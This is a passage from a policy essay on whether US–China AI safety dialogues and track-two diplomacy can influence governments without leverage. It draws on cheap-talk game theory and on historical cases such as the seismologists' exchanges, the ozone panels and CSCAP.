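| Ozone panels | Untested; governments kept supporting the treaty | Yes, in tighter limits on chemicals | Partly, along with cheap substitutes | At first, through trade restrictions and aid |

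Seven of the eleven cases continued after they lost political support or relations between the governments worsened. The two that stopped were the official AI talks in Geneva and the laboratory exchange, both run by governments. The talks ran into a dispute over American chips, and the exchange ran into disputes in the 1990s over American satellites and warhead designs. A government can suspend its own meetings to punish a rival or satisfy its legislature, but it gains much less by stopping an unofficial seminar.

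Continuing is fairly easy, however, and there are fewer clear answers about whether governments used the work or whether it caused policy to change. The clearest come from the seismologists and the AI safety institutes, who compared measurements and let governments decide how to respond. The older cases have fewer unknowns partly because there has been more time for their records to open. Evangelista could work in Soviet archives, while the summary reports from the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings are still private.

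### Why talk can work without leverage

Talk can matter even between rivals who can neither reward nor punish each other, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out when. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the sender can lie without penalty and the receiver can't check.

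Suppose a scientist knows how dangerous a new AI system is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an official chooses how strict the precautions will be on the same scale. Before they talk, the official thinks every level of danger is equally likely. The official wants the precautions to match the danger, and the scientist wants them stricter than that by an amount *b*. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the precautions chosen and those they wanted.

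If the official believed exact numbers, a scientist who saw a danger of 0.5 would report 0.5 + *b*. The official would expect this and discount the report, so only vaguer messages can be credible. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium, where neither person gains by changing how they talk or listen, the scientist in effect reports only which of several ranges the danger falls in.

The ranges follow from two conditions. The official, on hearing a range, chooses its midpoint, because that is the average danger within it. And a scientist who sees a danger exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other, so the boundary plus *b* must lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for the honesty of language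 models, gives the length of the lowest range when there are *N* of them as

(1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)) / *N*.

This length has to be positive, so *N* distinguishable messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With *b* = 0.05, this expression equals 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three are possible. With *b* = 0.2, it equals 0.8 for two messages and 2.4 for three, so at most two are possible.

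| Difference in aims (*b*) | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Official's choices | Share of expected squared error removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 or 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells the official nothing | none | 0.5 | 0% |

So talk can carry a lot of information without leverage, as long as the two sides want nearly the same thing. It carries less as their aims diverge, and at *b* = 0.25 the official gains nothing by listening.

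The ranges are also uneven. At *b* = 0.2, the scientist can credibly report that the danger is below 0.1, because someone who wants strict precautions has no reason to understate it. But the scientist can't credibly report how far above 0.1 the danger is. This is a problem for scientists whose public warnings have been urgent for years, since officials can't easily tell a very serious warning from an ordinary one.

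In relations between states, *b* depends on what the speaker is asking for. If American experts urge China to pause AI training, Chinese officials may suspect that the Americans want more restraint from China than is good for China. If the same experts warn about criminals who could use AI to attack banks in both countries, the officials have less reason to be suspicious. A proposal that binds both sides equally may also reduce *b*, which could be one reason Soviet scientists came to accept American arguments for limiting missile defences. Nobody can measure *b* for Washington and Beijing, so the model can help compare topics but not predict how many messages will get through.

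Talks can be useless even when the two sides' interests are close. The model always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. Two governments that both want to avoid accidents can still babble if neither expects the other to say anything true. When interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium is equivalent to babbling, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*.

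Suspicion can also lead to worse decisions. At *b* = 0.2, the official's expected squared error is about 0.061, but it would be 0.04 if the official let the scientist choose the precautions, even though they would always be too strict. No government will let a rival's experts choose its AI policy, but the comparison shows how much both sides could gain from evidence that the listener can check.

### What the model leaves out

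The scientist and the official in the model talk only once, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met 14 times. Someone who exaggerates in one round may not be believed in the next. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies the same model with repeated meetings and finds that the sender can tell the truth in return for a compromise over how the receiver uses it. The compromise favours the receiver but still requires the receiver to give something up. If that is right, a government that listens for years and never adjusts its policy should expect the other side's experts to become less frank.

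The model also excludes verification. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In the standard versions of those models, people with reassuring evidence show it because silence looks bad, and the listener infers that those who stay silent have none. The Soviet Union did something like this when it let American scientists install seismometers in Kazakhstan. AI evaluators do it on a small scale when they share code and logs, so that colleagues can rerun a test instead of trusting the reported score. Much about AI is hard to verify this way, particularly what a company's unreleased models can do.

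Domestic politics matters because leaders and experts rarely have only one audience. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) shows that a sender facing two receivers can sometimes inform them in public even when private messages to either would convey nothing, because an exaggeration aimed at one audience may backfire with the other. When Xi says in Washington that AI must stay under human control, Chinese companies and local officials hear it too, so the statement is harder to disown than a private remark. Goltsman and Pavlov also find cases in which combining public and private messages conveys more than either alone. IDAIS does roughly this with its published statements and private briefings. Public statements can also mislead, because a leader may be talking mainly to voters. Trump's posts in September were a poor guide to what the American negotiators were arranging.

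The receiver in the model also knows what each message means, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams needed glossaries. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue, told China Daily that comparing definitions helps show where the two sides see risks differently. But a glossary can't bring the two governments' interests closer together.

Finally, *b* never changes in the model, while Haas's theory is largely about how experts change what governments want. The disagreement is only partial, because experts in the model can still change a policy without changing the aims behind it. The official in the example always wants precautions to match the danger, but will choose very different precautions after learning that the danger is 0.07 rather than 0.73. Haas thinks experts can change governments' aims too.

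### How often unofficial talks reach policy

Track two rarely leads directly to an official agreement, according to *The impact of Track Two diplomacy on international agreements* (Jones, 2026). It usually contributes indirectly, by opening contact between parties that may not recognise each other and by letting them consider new ideas away from official negotiations. There does not seem to be a good estimate of how often this affects policy, because nobody has a full list of the dialogues.

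The closest thing to such a list is a review that the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) commissioned of more than 100 dialogue projects it had funded. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) reports that just over 30% of these projects aimed to produce proposals for official talks, while more than half aimed to build relationships. It would be unfair to judge the second group by the treaties they produced, but a funder who wants to influence policy also can't assume that a typical dialogue is trying to.

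Two assessments of the same organisation, one favourable and one sceptical, give a better idea of what influence usually amounts to. The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) is a network of research institutes founded in 1993 to support official security talks in the region. *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Ball and Kwa, 2010) calls its achievements "extraordinary". In 2001 CSCAP's official counterpart, the ASEAN Regional Forum, adopted a definition and principles of preventive diplomacy that a CSCAP working group had written. The Forum also took up several of CSCAP's agreements on managing the oceans.

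David Capie's article *When does track two matter?* (2010) draws on interviews and observation of meetings, and is much less favourable about CSCAP and a similar South-East Asian network. Capie found little evidence that either had caused the major institutional changes that other scholars described, and he concluded that their influence on governments had declined.

Both accounts can be true. The Forum did adopt CSCAP's principles, but nine years later it had done little with them. In 2010 one of Ball and Kwa's own contributors, Ralph Cossa, was still urging it to "put words into action". The IPCC has had a similar experience on a larger scale, since governments approve its findings but continue to emit greenhouse gases.

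In *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy*, Cuhadar (2009) compared four unofficial Israeli–Palestinian initiatives, on water and on Jerusalem. They influenced the process of the official negotiations more than their outcome. On the one occasion Cuhadar found when an initiative contributed to the outcome, the organisers had worked effectively to pass on their ideas, the negotiators were open to outside information, and political leaders wanted to act. Initiatives did worse when their ideas or participants reached the negotiators on only one side. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may have this problem while Kahl's party is out of power.

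Ideas reach governments by several routes. Global Brief describes the transfer of ideas and sometimes people. Fisher and colleagues add networks of experts whom negotiators can call on, and practical objects such as maps. They also find that official mediators helped carry ideas from workshops into Israeli–Palestinian negotiations. Washington and Beijing have no mediator for AI, so experts have to reach officials themselves. Capie, whose work Fisher and colleagues also review, argues that governments are most likely to adopt outside ideas in periods of change, when officials are looking for new ones. The months after the Hugging Face break-in were probably such a period.

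The only large statistical study gives some support to the view that leverage is essential. Böhmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, attributes the advantage of official mediators to their greater leverage and resources. The study corrects statistically for the fact that mediated conflicts are not a random sample. But it covers third parties trying to settle conflicts, and a mediator who needs concessions from two enemies probably needs more leverage than two teams of experts comparing ways to test software.

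This research almost certainly gives too favourable a picture. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence on whether dialogues reach policy comes from single case studies, and one of the main comparative studies looked at well-regarded dialogues. Historians are unlikely to study a dialogue that met twice and achieved nothing. Organisers also write many of the accounts, and the need for future grants gives them a reason to report success. The bias also makes it harder to tell why dialogues succeed. If researchers study only successful dialogues and find that all of them had trusted participants with good access, they still don't know whether the failures had the same advantages.

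Funders could reduce this problem cheaply by publicly listing every dialogue and its aims when they make the grant, and by asking someone unconnected with the organisers to look for results five years later.

### Conditions that seem to help

When a decision is scheduled, the people making it need an answer from the experts, as they did from the ozone panels. Something similar may have happened with the official AI talks. In a July 2026 Brookings recording, Ryan Hass pointed out that Trump and Xi had announced the talks in May, knowing that they would meet again in September. That created an expectation of progress by then, and in September they announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The UN panel also has a date, in May 2027, but the Global Dialogue has no agreed limits to review, so its members can hear from the panel without deciding anything.

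Channels also do better when they have work to do between crises. The seismologists always had earthquakes to measure, and the AI safety institutes always have new models to test. After the Geneva talks in 2024, officials had no such task to bring them back. The September agreement may be an improvement. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that its emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The staff of a channel that opens only after an accident might have nothing to do for years.

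Having several sponsors can protect a channel if one withdraws. A single decision by the UK government could put the International AI Safety Report at risk, as could one by the Minderoo Foundation for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. But a sponsor with a vote can obstruct the work, as the IPCC's deadlock over its timetable shows. It is probably safest to have several funders, none of whom can block publication. The UN panel comes closest to this, although it still doesn't publish how much each donor gives.

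People who move between research and government carry ideas with them. Officials are instinctively wary of outside ideas, partly because they fear losing control of an issue, as Canadian Government Executive explains. Organisers therefore often invite retired senior officials, whose former colleagues will take their calls. But people with access want to keep it. *Engagement or entrapment* argues that scholars who helped to build Asia's regional institutions later found it difficult to criticise them. Ball and Kwa's volume describes how specialists in CSCAP likewise tended to limit themselves to ideas that governments would accept. Herman Kraft calls this an autonomy dilemma, because participants gain influence but think less independently as they get closer to officials. It would therefore be sensible for a group to include a few people who don't want a government job.

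A narrow, shared danger helps because, as the cheap-talk model suggests, it keeps *b* small. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the official dialogue stick to technical risks such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. They also recommend an exchange of good practice rather than a negotiation. The narrower agenda would remove most of the subjects on which each side has a strong reason to mislead the other, but it would be incomplete, because some of those subjects are among the most important.

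With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much each condition matters. The ozone panels had nearly all of them, along with cheap substitutes for CFCs, so we can't tell from their success which was essential. The seismologists worked for almost two decades without a scheduled decision and still succeeded. The weapons laboratories' exchange had a narrow shared danger, practical work and well-connected participants, but it collapsed once Congress took an interest. The conditions probably improve a channel's chances, but they do not protect it from a serious political quarrel.

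### Which position fits the evidence

People who want governments and funders to build channels now are mostly right that channels last. They also have a good argument for starting early, since the seismologists needed eight years to reach their first large test. There is less evidence that a channel will be useful whenever a government returns to it. Pugwash veterans knew whom to contact when Reagan revived missile defence, but the Geneva talks went badly even though the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had by then been meeting for more than four years.

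Talks can produce results without leverage. American environmentalists got seismometers into Kazakhstan with no leverage, and China closed down illegal CFC-11 production long after rich countries had lost control of the market. In the 1990s the United States had an enormous lead in nuclear weapons but could not get the laboratory exchange restarted. Leverage seems necessary when one side wants a major concession from the other, such as access to unreleased models or a pause in training. The hawks' argument that talks change nothing without leverage is therefore more convincing for the ambitious proposals for US–China talks than for the modest ones the governments have adopted.

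The cases best fit the view that channels help governments do what they already want. This view explains why the seismologists succeeded after years of waiting, why the official AI talks restarted and why climate science did not lead to quick cuts in emissions. But observers often infer what a government wanted from what it later did, and by that reasoning no expert could ever count as having changed a government's mind.

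DuPont is a harder case for this view, because it was on record opposing dramatic cuts in CFCs only weeks before it reversed course, just after new scientific findings. It presumably wanted the same things throughout, such as profits and a decent reputation, but the findings changed how it could get them. Channels may matter most when, as here, the listener has an open question that evidence can answer. For AI, such a question might be whether a particular open-weight model would let criminals shut down a power grid, unlike the question of whether China or the United States should lead in AI.

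### What the channels cost

The most obvious burden is time. If 40 people each spent four days on a round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, including travel and preparation, 14 rounds would have taken about 2,240 working days, or roughly ten years of one person's work. This is a rough guess, but the total is small compared with what either government spends on AI. The dialogue may even save officials time if the experts prepare ideas well.

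The burden is heavier for the few people who are in demand across every channel. Bengio, for example, has a leading role in the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel, IDAIS and the Singapore Consensus. A new dialogue that takes a week of his time may weaken an existing one. Unofficial security dialogues in Asia have already had this problem. By 1993–94, the region had more than one such meeting a week, according to Ball and Kwa, and two of their contributors think CSCAP later became "a victim of its own success" as the field grew crowded.

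False reassurance could do more harm. The head of the Soviet Pugwash group credited the Biological Weapons Convention to Pugwash proposals, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme anyway. The scientists were not to blame, and the treaty had no inspections, but governments that relied on the treaty were less safe than they thought. An AI incident channel could create similar false confidence if ministers assumed that Beijing or Washington would warn them in time.

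Experts can unintentionally mislead officials by repeating a false claim they heard from a counterpart they like. Ruhl, who wrote the Founders Pledge study of track two, suggests that organisers ask for evidence when participants make claims about specific capabilities, and note in their briefings when none was given. This seems easy and would help officials decide how much to discount what they read. Ruhl also advises organisers to keep governments informed, so that an unofficial meeting doesn't interfere with an official one.

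Talks can also be a way to put off action. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* describes research by the political scientist Eric Min, who collected daily data on battles and negotiations in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Min found that minor powers are far more likely than major ones to be pressured into negotiations that achieve nothing. The United States and China are harder to pressure, so if their AI talks achieve nothing, it will probably be because one or both of them find that convenient.

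There is little sign so far that the AI talks have delayed anything. The United States reportedly tightened its limits on advanced chips shortly before the Shenzhen summit, which would be surprising if the talks were restraining it. The risk of delay may be greater in domestic regulation. A government that doesn't want to regulate its own AI companies could say for years that it is waiting for an agreement with its rival. Deadlines make this harder, but only if somebody notices when they pass. Both governments promised an exchange on AI by the end of November, and neither seems to have announced that it took place.
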